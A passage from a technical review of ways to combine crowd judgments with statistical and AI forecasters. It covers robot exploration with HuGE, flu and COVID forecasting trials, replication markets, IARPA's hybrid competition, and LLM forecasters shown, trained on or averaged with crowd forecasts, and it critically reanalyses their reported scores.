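Another design uses crowd judgments to guide where a learner explores, but not to determine what it learns there. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to robots in a system called HuGE. A robot rewarded only for finishing a long task has almost nothing to learn from, because random movements rarely finish one. Many earlier systems therefore estimated a reward from people's comparisons of the robot's attempts and trained the robot to maximise it. If those comparisons are poor, the robot learns to do the wrong thing.

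HuGE asks people which of two situations is closer to the goal and uses the answers to estimate the distance from each situation to the goal. It then picks a promising situation that the robot has already reached, sends the robot back there and lets it explore at random. The chance of picking a situation falls as its estimated distance, f, rises:

P(situation) ∝ exp(−αf)

HuGE trains the robot's policy, the rule that selects its actions, on recordings of these trips. If the robot sets out for a kettle and ends up at a cupboard, the recording is still a correct example of how to reach the cupboard, so HuGE relabels it with the cupboard as the goal before training on it. This step uses no human judgments, so a wrong comparison wastes time but does not make the training examples incorrect.

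In the crowd experiment, 109 people in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen task. Thirty comparisons took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned faster from these comparisons than from simulated answers or from 1,670 comparisons by four people. The larger group also supplied about 1,000 more comparisons, so this doesn't establish that a varied crowd was better than a small one. Torne and colleagues also gave a real robot arm five demonstrations, then trained it to pick up and place objects using about 130 comparisons over 20 hours.

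When the researchers added a lot of noise to the feedback in simulation, learning took longer but still succeeded. They argue that even wrong or missing feedback only slows the search. That holds given unlimited time, since every situation keeps some chance of being selected, but the chance can be tiny. Suppose the crowd rates three situations at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the goal, and the third is the one that actually leads there. With α set to 1, HuGE picks it 9% of the time. With α set to 5, HuGE picks it about once in 22,000 tries, which is more than a real robot could make before wearing out. So α sets how much weight the crowd's ratings get. Too much weight can't introduce false information into the final policy, but it can keep the policy from ever learning how to reach the goal.

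The separation also has limits, because HuGE learns how to reach places rather than a model that predicts events, and people still choose the goal. The separation works because the robot can check for itself where it has ended up. A forecaster could use the same design by asking a crowd which news stories to read, since the stories and the eventual outcome would then set the probability. There is no obvious way to apply the design to questions that only people's opinions can answer.

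### A mistake planted on purpose

Adding noise to people's answers is an easy test for a crowd method. An error that most of the crowd shares is a harder one, but none of these experiments deliberately created such an error and measured how much evidence it took to remove. The closest example is the false warning about green blocks, which reached one person and one copy of the agent.

The games would suit such an experiment well because the experimenters wrote the rules and would know exactly which beliefs were wrong, which is seldom possible with a crowd's beliefs about the world. Researchers could give an agent ten advisers who all believe the same false rule. In one version, the advisers would have learned it from a single message, and in the other, each would have been misled separately by an unlucky game. The agent would receive the same ten warnings in both. Researchers could then count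 the lives it needed to discover the truth, with and without forced exploration, to measure how much treating copied advice as independent slows learning.

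## Field trials that join crowd forecasts to statistical models

McAndrew and colleagues tested whether a crowd's forecasts improve an epidemic model's predictions by fitting the model to the same hospital data with and without the forecasts. They did this for the 2023/24 flu season in the United States. Between October and early March, 25 people on Metaculus made 696 forecasts for ten states, predicting the week in which flu hospitalizations would peak and how many there would be that week.

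### The epidemic model

The model tracks the people in a state who can still catch flu (S), those newly infected (i) and those newly in hospital (h). Each day it updates them as follows:

F(t) = exp[−λ(t) × Σ_j i(t − j) a(j)]

S(t) = F(t) × S(t − 1)

i(t) = [1 − F(t)] × S(t − 1)

h(t) = Σ_j i(t − j + 1) q(j)

F(t) is the share of susceptible people who escape infection that day. It falls when many people have caught flu recently and when the transmission rate, λ(t), is high. The weights a(j) describe how infectious people are j days after infection, and q(j) describes the delay before they reach hospital. The transmission rate follows a bell-shaped curve over the season, plus random variation. The model sums daily hospitalizations into weekly totals and treats the reported counts as Poisson draws with those totals as their means.

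Early in a season, hospital counts say little about how many people are susceptible. Suppose ten people have flu, and each infects an average of 1.5 others a week later. These are the new infections if the susceptible pool is small or large:

| | 10,000 susceptible | 100,000 susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Week 5 | 73 | 76 |
| Week 10 | 399 | 554 |
| Peak | 636 (week 13) | 6,309 (week 19) |

In week 5, random variation could easily hide the difference between the two epidemics, even though one will peak ten times as high as the other.

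The model's priors add little information. The share of people susceptible at the start has a Beta(½, ½) prior, which gives a 20% probability to shares above 90%. The published equations also have no separate term for the small fraction of infections that end in hospital. If the susceptible share applies to a state's whole population, the model gives meaningful probability at the start of the season to some epidemics far larger than any real flu season.

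### Adding the crowd's peak

Every set of parameters, θ, implies a peak week, τ, and a peak size, ρ. Metaculus combined its users' forecasts into one density for each, giving more weight to people with better records. McAndrew and colleagues then multiplied the usual posterior by both densities:

p(θ | data, crowd) ∝ p(θ) × Π_t Poisson(o(t) | h(t)) × e^ω × f_week(τ) × f_size(ρ)

Here o(t) is the reported count and ω is meant to set the crowd's weight. In the example above, suppose the data leave the two epidemics equally likely, and the crowd's combined density is 20 times as high at the smaller, earlier peak as at the larger, later one. The odds then go from 1:1 to 20:1 in favour of the smaller susceptible pool, even though the crowd forecast the peak and not susceptibility.

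The forecasters covered only ten states, so the researchers estimated crowd forecasts for the other forty. They scaled each state's weekly counts by its maximum so far, then fitted each remaining state's curve as a weighted average of the ten. If the fit for New Jersey was 70% New York and 30% Pennsylvania, its crowd density would be a 70:30 mixture of those two states' densities, converted back to New Jersey's scale. The estimated forecasts were about as good as the originals for the peak week but significantly worse for the peak size.

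### Better at long range, worse at short range

McAndrew and colleagues scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the outcome. They divided each score by the score of a control, the same model without the crowd, and subtracted one. A relative score of −0.86 therefore means a score 86% lower than the control's, and a positive relative score means a forecast worse than the control's.

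| Forecast made | Peak size: model with crowd | Peak size: crowd alone | Peak week: model with crowd | Peak week: crowd alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks before peak | −0.86 | −0.94 | −0.66 | −0.54 |
| At peak | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.77 |
| 4 weeks after peak | −0.47 | +4.26 | −0.25 | −0.91 |

Four weeks before the peak, the combined model and the crowd alone did about equally well, so nearly all the improvement came from the crowd. Four weeks after the peak, the crowd's forecasts of its size scored more than five times as badly as the control's, because by then the hospital data left little doubt about the size. The combined model avoided most of this loss of accuracy, but its advantage over the control was no longer statistically significant.

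The crowd had forecast only the peak, but the combined model also produced a forecast for every week. Its forecasts were better than the control's when they were made at least five weeks before the peak and for dates more than four weeks ahead. Near the peak, its forecasts for one to four weeks ahead got worse. On average, the relative score (lower is better) fell by about 0.07 for each extra week ahead and rose by about 0.04 for each week closer to the peak.

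McAndrew and colleagues argue that the long-range gain matters more because most policies take over four weeks to have an effect. That's reasonable for a vaccination campaign, but a hospital deciding how many nurses it needed for the following week would have done better with the control.

The researchers attribute both results to the number of susceptible people. The crowd's forecasts lowered the model's estimate of that number, which ruled out explosive growth. In Texas, the combined model's forecast from 23 December missed a period of rapid growth that the control predicted. But the control also projected that the growth would continue and overshot, while the combined model was more accurate at long range.

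The crowd often predicted later and higher peaks than the real ones, although its 95% intervals included the truth in most states as early as ten weeks before the peak. A forecast that is too high can still be useful if the model's own forecast is much higher. If the small epidemic in the example is the real one, a crowd that expects a peak of 1,000 in week 15 is too high and too late, but adding its forecast still makes a peak of 6,309 in week 19 much less likely under the model. The crowd's late peaks may also have contributed to the short-range losses, because a later peak can accompany slower growth now.

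### Did the model need a crowd?

A crowd may not be the only way to fix the control's obvious flaw. Researchers at the University of Texas have developed a correction called epimodulation, which slows a model's projected growth as immunity builds, without using a crowd. According to PreventionWeb, it improved forecasts of hospital admissions by up to 55% during epidemic peaks and didn't make them worse at other times.

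An uncorrected model can be easy to beat. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), an uncorrected curve-fitting model had a weighted interval score, where lower is better, of 30 on flu admissions, compared with 22.3 for a naive forecast and 19.6 for an ensemble of models. The influenza trial needed a third version of its model, with a realistic limit on susceptibility but no crowd forecasts, to separate the forecasters' knowledge of that winter from general knowledge about epidemics.

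An earlier experiment suggests that general knowledge accounts for at least part of the benefit. McAndrew and colleagues showed 3,000 people simulated hospital data from a current season and two past ones and asked them to predict the peak. Adding these predictions to a model made it more accurate than two control models. Because the epidemic was simulated, participants couldn't have known anything about the circulating strain or that year's vaccine, so any information they added came from how they read the curves.

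The influenza trial also covered only one season. The same viruses spread through all fifty states that winter, so the small p-values for differences between the models make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The next season shows how the method could fail. In November 2024, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues gave 114 public health officials and disease modellers five minutes per question to forecast flu in Pennsylvania (*Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, 2025). Weekly hospitalizations had peaked at 200, 1,299 and 933 in the three previous seasons, and several participants said they expected another peak of around 1,000. The actual peak was 4,318. The group had assigned a 5% probability to the range containing that number, and a simple statistical model had assigned 7%.

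The group was better at ruling out very small peaks, giving a 3% chance to fewer than 200 hospitalizations, while the model gave 21%. It also better forecast which strain would dominate, giving 25% to the correct range for H3's share of cases, compared with the model's 6%. Hoyt and colleagues compared the two sets of forecasts but did not combine them. If they had used the group's peak forecast as McAndrew and colleagues used Metaculus's, the combined model would have given less probability to a very small peak, but it might also have given even less to the large peak that occurred.

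### A weight that cancels

In the published formula, ω has no effect on the forecasts, because e^ω is a constant factor that cancels. McAndrew and colleagues set ω to 1, intending to give the crowd and the hospital data the same weight, but 0 or 10 would have given the same forecasts. Letting ω change during the season, as they suggest, would not help, because it would still be one constant on any given date.

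A power on the crowd's density would change its influence. Suppose the data alone put the peak at 6,000 hospitalizations with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the crowd puts it at 3,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. If both densities are bell curves, raising the crowd's to the power w divides its variance by w:

| Power, w | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
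| 0.25 | 4,500 | 1,414 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 894 |
| 4 | 3,176 | 485 |

The trial in effect used a power of one, which leaves the crowd's stated uncertainty unchanged. A power of four would be right only if the crowd had greatly overstated its uncertainty. A power below one would be right if the forecasters were overconfident or had already used the same hospital data. Estimating the power requires data from several past seasons.

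McAndrew and colleagues also propose relying on the hospital data for the first four weeks and giving the crowd more weight after that. A single posterior can't do this, because the same parameters produce every week's forecast. The modeller could instead fit the model twice, with a low power for short-range forecasts and a higher one for the rest.

The formula also treats the crowd's forecasts of the peak week and the peak size as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is probably wrong. Suppose forecasters think the season will be either early and severe or late and mild, with equal probability. Multiplying the two densities gives 25% to each of the four combinations, so half the probability goes to seasons that nobody expects. Metaculus asked about week and size in separate questions, so the model had no information about how forecasters thought they were related. A conditional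 question, such as how high the peak would be if it came before January, would have provided some of that information.

### Averaging finished forecasts

In an earlier trial, McAndrew and colleagues averaged crowd forecasts with those from epidemic models, without changing the models. From January to June 2021, 68 people on Metaculus and 323 on a similar site, Good Judgment Open, forecast US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. The researchers combined these forecasts with those from 46 computational models by averaging quantiles. For example, if one forecaster's median is 400,000 cases and another's is 500,000, equal weights give a combined median of 450,000. The other quantiles are calculated the same way. The researchers also tried weights based on past scores.

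The average human forecaster had missed 71% of the forecasts by the models' deadline, compared with 34% for the average model. The researchers tested ten combinations of two rules for deciding whom to include and five ways of filling in missing forecasts.

Adding crowd forecasts to statistical models improved forecasts of cases but not of deaths. The researchers suggest that models forecast deaths well because they can use reported cases as an early signal, which the survey questions did not point out to people.

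The improvement for cases is based on only six surveys. In the published version, the best of the ten combinations lowered the average score by 8,624. In the preprint, McAndrew and colleagues reported that a different combination did best, lowering the score by 6,111, with a one-sided p-value just under 0.043. A two-sided test would roughly double that p-value. Neither figure is adjusted for having tried ten combinations. The simplest method, equal weights for forecasters who had missed nothing, lowered the score by about 2,800, and in the preprint this difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

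In all six surveys, the crowd's and the models' median forecasts of cases were wrong in the same direction, so averaging them could not remove the error. Cases and deaths were declining for most of the period, so the trial couldn't show whether a crowd helps a group of models anticipate a peak.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) tried a third way of combining people and models in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*. Some participants forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), and a simulation turned their answers into forecasts of cases and deaths. Others forecast cases and deaths directly. The study ran for 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, with a median of 17 participants a week.

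Two weeks ahead, the reproduction-number forecasts of cases scored 7% better than an ensemble of models on the logarithm of the count, but 20% worse on the count itself. For deaths, they scored about twice as badly as the ensemble on both measures, while the direct forecasts did about as well as the ensemble or better. Participants could see the cases their reproduction number implied, but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the simulation's assumed death rate. A crowd's sensible belief about one variable can therefore produce a poor forecast of another if the model connecting them is wrong.

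### People and programs in one market

A market can also combine crowd forecasts with statistical models. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), researchers and trading programs bet on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The programs were trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. Ninety-seven researchers took part in six live events in 2023, and each event covered five findings from one field.

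The market's rules affected how much influence people and programs each had. Each program had $500 and each person had $25 per finding, but everyone could buy only one share at a time. The designers adjusted how far each trade moved the price and how many programs could trade at once, so that neither side would dominate. These settings served as a pseudo-count, but no one could tell from them how much of the final price came from people.

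Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or beat the alternatives. Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that the results don't support this, because with only five findings per field and no measure of uncertainty, the differences could easily be noise. They also point out that the market with only programs predicted success for all 30 findings, at prices between about $0.62 and $0.76.

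Seventeen of the 30 findings replicated, so predicting success every time was right 57% of the time. The mixed markets were on the right side of $0.50 for 16. These are the Brier scores implied by the final prices:

| Findings | Programs only | People and programs | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, sociology and psychology (15) | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| All six fields (30) | 0.249 | 0.246 | – |

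A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.250. On this evidence, none of the markets could reliably tell which findings would replicate, and combining programs with people did not help. This is hard to see in the paper's measure, average absolute error, because overconfidence can lower it. A forecaster who gave every finding a 100% chance would have had an average error of 0.433, lower than the mixed markets' 0.454.

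### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA ran the largest of these trials, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ended in May 2020. The agency reports a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. Over eight months in 2019, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and oil prices. SAGE's best official forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best from the control group, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

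Averaging machine forecasts with human ones produced very little of that gain. When Benjamin and colleagues used SAGE's method for aggregating human forecasts on the control group's forecasts, they got 31% of the improvement. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised this to 97%, and adding the machine models supplied the remaining 3%.

Some of SAGE's forecasters had already seen a model's prediction before answering, so the models contributed more than that 3%. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who could see model predictions had Brier scores 6% better than the combined forecasts of people who couldn't. Averaging in the models' forecasts improved the score by another 2–3%. None of these individual effects was statistically significant. Access to the predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones.

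A bigger problem with the control group comparison is the unequal number of forecasters. SAGE's best method used forecasts from all 1,085 people, including the 538 in the control group, while the control used only those 538. Some of the 10% gain may therefore come from having twice as many forecasters.

SAGE gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a clear series of past data, such as an exchange rate, and the weight of four on other questions. If eight equally weighted people answer a question, a model worth eight gets half the weight, but if 100 people answer, it gets only 7%. Models should therefore help most on questions that few people answer, and Benjamin and colleagues found this when they deleted forecasters at random. Accuracy fell as the crowd shrank, but it fell less when the average included the models.

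The models and the crowd also tended to do badly on different questions. The scores of the best model and the best human aggregate had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions. That left room for a better combination, but the researchers found no simple rule for deciding in advance which source to trust. Near the end of the competition, they trained a program to predict when a model would beat the crowd. It ranked a question where the model won above one where it lost 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

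## AI forecasters trained on, shown or averaged with crowd forecasts

Many of the statistical models in these trials used time series. A large language model can also read the news, so a crowd may add less to its forecasts. Researchers have tested how much a crowd adds by training models on past crowd forecasts, by putting the current crowd forecast in the prompt, and by averaging the crowd's forecast with the model's.

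### Training on past crowd forecasts

Dai and colleagues call their small correcting model the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. It takes a question and another model's forecast, such as 30%, and returns a mixture of five Beta distributions over the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the uncertainty in that forecast. Once trained, the calibrator is not given the crowd's forecast for the question it is answering.

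Training minimises the sum of two losses. If h(b) is the share of human forecasts that fall in bin b of a histogram, and q(b) is the probability that the calibrator's distribution gives to that bin, the losses are:

outcome loss = −ln(mean) if the event happens, −ln(1 − mean) if it doesn't

crowd loss = Σ_b h(b) × ln[h(b) / q(b)]

The outcome loss depends only on the distribution's mean, which is why one outcome couldn't distinguish Beta(3, 2) from Beta(30, 20) in the earlier example. Two outcomes of the same event could, because the chance of two yeses in a row is 40% under Beta(3, 2) and 36% under Beta(30, 20). But an election happens only once, so the calibrator has to learn the distribution's width from the crowd.

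Dai and colleagues tested this on 30,000 simulated questions. For events whose true distribution was Beta(50, 10), training on outcomes alone gave Beta(1.4, 0.4), which has roughly the right mean but is far too wide. Adding simulated human forecasts gave Beta(44.8, 9.1). However, those forecasts were random draws from the true distribution, so the crowd was right by construction.

The real data came from 11,355 questions on Metaculus and Polymarket. The calibrator learned from 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025. The researchers used 1,917 that resolved between April and July to choose settings, and tested the calibrator on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. By then, the training data of all the models they tested had ended. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

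| Model being corrected | Brier score before correction | Brier score, outcomes only | Brier score, outcomes and crowd | Calibration error, outcomes only | Calibration error, outcomes and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

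Human forecasts lowered the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as the score varied between training runs. The improvement is small but probably real, since it also appeared for three other models. Discrimination improved for all four models in the table, while calibration improved for two and got worse for two.

Most of the calibrator's benefit may not come from the crowd. In the test set, 83% of questions resolved as no, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141. Qwen3 8B's improvement from 0.185 to 0.138 could therefore come almost entirely from learning that most questions on these platforms resolve as no.

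The crowd scored 0.061, far better than any corrected model. That comparison is probably unfair to the models, because the Polymarket histograms include prices up to each market's close, when traders often knew or nearly knew the answer. These late prices also partly reveal the outcome during training, so some of what looks like learning from the crowd's judgment may be learning from outcomes. This may be why training on the crowd alone worked as well as training on both the crowd and outcomes.

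### What a biased crowd does to training

Dai and colleagues also distorted the human forecasts on purpose before training. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three runs with fixed settings:

| Human forecasts used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcomes only) | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| Undistorted | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| All raised by 10 points | 0.137 | 0.109 |
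| All lowered by 10 points | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| All moved halfway to 50% | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.138 |

Raising every crowd forecast by 10 points produced a calibration error of about 11 points, even though the calibrator was also learning from real outcomes. The crowd and outcome losses had equal weights, but the outcomes evidently did little to correct the crowd, so the two did not have equal influence on the calibrator. Lowering the forecasts did no harm only because most of the questions resolved as no.

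Discrimination barely changed in these tests because adding 10 points to every forecast leaves their order the same. None of the distortions in the stress test varied by subject, but real crowd biases can. In Gilead's study, the biases for conflicts and elections ran in opposite directions, which would put some questions in the wrong order.

A small crowd can also make the Brier score slightly worse. The score was 0.129 with only a tenth of the human forecasts for each question, higher than with none, though discrimination was still better.

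Other developers train forecasters on outcomes alone, rewarding each forecast according to what happened. Two such forecasters, OpenForecaster-8B and Future-as-a-label-32B, start from the two Qwen3 models in the table and scored 0.157 and 0.137 on the same test. The calibrator scored 0.137 and 0.133 when it corrected the forecasts of those Qwen3 models. Training on crowd forecasts explains little of this advantage, because the calibrator also beat both forecasters when it was trained on outcomes alone. A likelier reason is that the calibrator trained on questions from the same two platforms as the test, while the other two trained mostly or entirely on questions generated from news articles.

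### Showing the crowd's number to a model

Training on a crowd's past forecasts can teach a model the crowd's habits, but not what the crowd knows this week. The model can get that information if the prompt includes the crowd's current forecast. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, works in up to ten steps. At each step, an LLM chooses a search or another tool and updates short notes containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The system combines five independent runs.

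Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half asked about data series such as share prices and temperatures. Only the first half, the market questions, came with a crowd forecast. The scores are on the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. On the market questions, submitting the crowd's forecast unchanged scored 81.5, which corresponds to a mean Brier score of 0.034. The full system scored 83.8, a Brier score of 0.026. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it came entirely from the November questions, where the system was 5.1 points ahead, compared with 0.1 points behind in October.

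The system significantly beat a simple baseline over all 400 questions, but this was because of its results on the data questions, which had no crowd forecast. It scored 62.7 on those, against 58.3 for a baseline that always gave the usual frequency for that kind of question. For temperatures, the system didn't use an LLM and relied on a count of past temperatures at the same time of year.

Even the 2.3-point lead on market questions may overstate what the LLM added. ForecastBench records the market price ten days before forecasts are due, so the system could read ten more days of news and could often look up newer prices too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public records, compared the recorded price with the price on the due date for 3,175 questions. The recorded price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later one 0.0767, a difference of 1.3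 points on the index. The system would therefore probably have had a smaller lead over an up-to-date price.

Comparing the same system with and without the crowd forecast shows what the forecast adds. Murphy reports that showing it to the system substantially improves scores on market questions. ForecastBench's organisers run simpler systems, their baseline models, twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus found that the price improved the index in 29 of 30 such comparisons, by a median of 15.7 points. Without the price, the median score was 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%.

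The price is worth much less to a system that can search. The technical report *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives Brier scores for all four combinations on 76 market questions from ForecastBench:

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| LLM without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| LLM with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Search lowered the LLM's score by about 0.03 with or without the price, and the price lowered it by about 0.01 with or without search. On these questions, reading the news improved the LLM's score about three times as much as seeing the crowd's price did.

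### Worse than copying

A model shown the crowd's forecast could match the crowd's score by repeating that forecast, so a worse score means the model's changes made the forecast less accurate. This happens often. In Bridgewater's test, the LLM without search scored 0.103 when shown the market price, which was worse than the price alone. ForecastBench's baseline models had a median score of 68.1 when shown the price, while copying it would have scored about 70.9.

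Search does not always prevent this. Murphy ran three LLMs with the price and web search but without the structured notes, and they scored between 78.9 and 80.4 on the market questions, below the crowd's 81.5. Adding the notes raised two of them to 84.2 and 83.1 and made their repeated runs agree much more closely, but it slightly lowered the third, to 79.8. Keeping a written record of the evidence may stop a model from abandoning a good starting estimate because of the latest search result, though the experiment can't separate this from other effects, such as better search queries.

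The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied 856 contracts on the Kalshi market about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 recent news and a transcript of the company's previous call, and took the market price from a week before the next call.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
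|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with news and transcript | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| The same, with the price as one more fact | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat the price as a prior and update it | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 0.065 |

Telling the model to start from the market price and update it removed most of the error from using the price badly. It also gave the best calibration in the table, but the Brier score was still worse than the market's, so the model's forecasts must have discriminated less well than the price.

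The model did relatively well when market prices were closer to 50%. Among the 70 contracts for which the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50%, the model was more accurate on 22 of the 38 priced between 50% and 70%, but on only 6 of the other 32. The 22 wins are too few to show that the model is better than the market at middling prices, but the 26 losses among the other contracts are good evidence that its forecasts should not override the market when prices are more extreme.

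### Two studies of averaging

Averaging a model's forecast with the crowd's doesn't depend on how the model uses the crowd's number. The two most informative studies reached opposite conclusions about whether averaging helps.

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system in which ten agents search the news independently, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step moves the forecast away from 50%. Its developers tested it on 322 heavily traded markets that resolved in April and May 2025, with forecasts for five dates in each. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. Combining the two forecasts, with a third of the weight on the system, gave a score of 0.106, better than either alone.

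In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 prediction market questions that were still open in September 2026, repeating the searches every two days. After the questions had resolved, they gave the saved results to four LLMs, without the market price. On the last forecast before each event, the market scored 0.176 (lower is better), the best LLM 0.217 and the average of the four 0.219. Blending that average with the market also scored worse than the market alone, at 0.189 with equal weights and 0.179 with 80% of the weight on the market.

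The earlier rule, that a crowd's squared error is its members' average error minus their spread of opinion, helps to explain the disagreement. For two sets of forecasts, if w is the AI's weight and D is the mean squared difference between them, the rule becomes:

blend's Brier score = (1 − w) × market's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

When w is small, adding the AI changes the score by roughly w × (AI's score − market's score − D). Blending can therefore beat the market only if D is larger than the gap between the two scores. The studies don't report D, but we can work it out from the scores they do report. Kim and colleagues also tested a blend, with 70% of the weight on the price:

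| Study | Market | AI | Gap | D (calculated) | Best blend reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.106 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.139 |
| Tao and colleagues, four LLMs | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.179 |

The AI and market forecasts differed by similar amounts in the first and last studies, typically 21 and 18 percentage points, but the gap in accuracy was nearly three times as large in the study by Tao and colleagues. On their questions, no positive weight on the LLMs' forecasts would have beaten the market.

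Kim and colleagues report that their blend outperformed the market, but only by 0.001. One sentence in the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain about five times as large, but all the tables give 0.1402. The 856 contracts also came from only 70 earnings calls, so chance could easily account for the gain. D is small in their study because GPT-5.1 already had the market price in its prompt, so there was less disagreement for averaging to benefit from.

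The same thing probably explains why blending made Bridgewater's system slightly worse on the 76 ForecastBench questions, raising its score from 0.075 to 0.079. That version of the system had already seen the market price, so the market's low weight of 0.14 doesn't show that the price was nearly useless.

### Why the results differ

The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain why the LLMs were so much further behind the market in Tao and colleagues' study, because it should have made the gap smaller. Tao and colleagues dropped any market priced below 10% or above 90%, so their questions were more uncertain, and Dominus found that the average ForecastBench entrant does best relative to the market on uncertain questions. Tao and colleagues also included many sports questions, which Bridgewater had excluded, and on standard sports contracts the LLMs were within 0.004 of the market.

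Bridgewater's system may also have seen leaked answers, which would be more serious. It searched the web after the markets had resolved, though with filters to exclude later information. Tao and colleagues tested such filters by repeating their searches after 60 questions had settled. Even with the search services' own date filters on, the results practically revealed the answer for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. With the results that leaked the most, one LLM's Brier score was 0.080, far better than the market's.

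Bridgewater took more precautions against leaks. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information, and found that removing suspicious results hardly changed the score. However, they ran that check on ForecastBench questions, and the program that flagged leaks caught only 16 of the 25 in a sample checked by hand. They also tested the system on markets that were still open, where leaks were impossible. On the 64 that soon closed, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. That is too few markets to show that the system was better, but the result suggests that leaks do not account for most of its accuracy.

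Murphy also searched after the outcomes were known. A second model flagged leaks in 1.5% of the search results that the agent saw, but these were spread over 14 of the 76 October questions that involved a web search. A single leaked result can give away the answer to a question, so the share of questions affected matters more than the share of results.

The way the systems searched probably explains more of the gap. Bridgewater's agents chose their own searches and followed up what they found. In the other study, a separate program planned a few searches for each question, and the LLMs read excerpts from the results. The researchers used an LLM to examine the cases where these forecasts were furthest behind the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the searches had missed as to information the LLMs had misread. For one album that sold 61,000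 copies, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance to more than 50,000.

Changing the search service changed one LLM's score by as much as 0.043, but even with the best of the four services, the LLM was 0.036 behind the market. A fairer test of averaging would use live questions and let the AI search as freely as traders do.

With 144 resolved questions, the difference between 0.179 and 0.176 could also be due to chance. The study is good evidence that these LLMs added nothing useful to the market, but it does little to show that giving them a small weight makes forecasts worse.

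Tao and colleagues also showed the market's prices to one of the LLMs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, while it traded. This cut its disagreement with the market by about half, as an equal-weight average would. Over all the forecast dates, seeing the prices improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. The equal-weight average of the market and all four LLMs was 0.006 worse than the market. On this evidence, an LLM that can see the price is not much better than a fixed formula at determining when to rely on it.

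### Parity with the best human forecasters

AI systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters, which makes it more important to know how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from crowds. In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 on the overall index of ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July, the institute reported that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters, and that a system called Cassi was the first to rank above them on market questions. By August, Cassi had 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters 75.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

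Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts all dated from one exercise in July 2024. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had received. Dominus then used 423,396 resolved forecasts to test each entrant against the market. Of the 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entrants would beat the market by luck.

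The test compared each forecast with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so it doesn't establish Dominus's claim that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown. An entrant that copied the price in its prompt would be expected to lose this comparison, and with enough questions it could have been one of the 442. The 527 may also include some of ForecastBench's own runs that were given no price.

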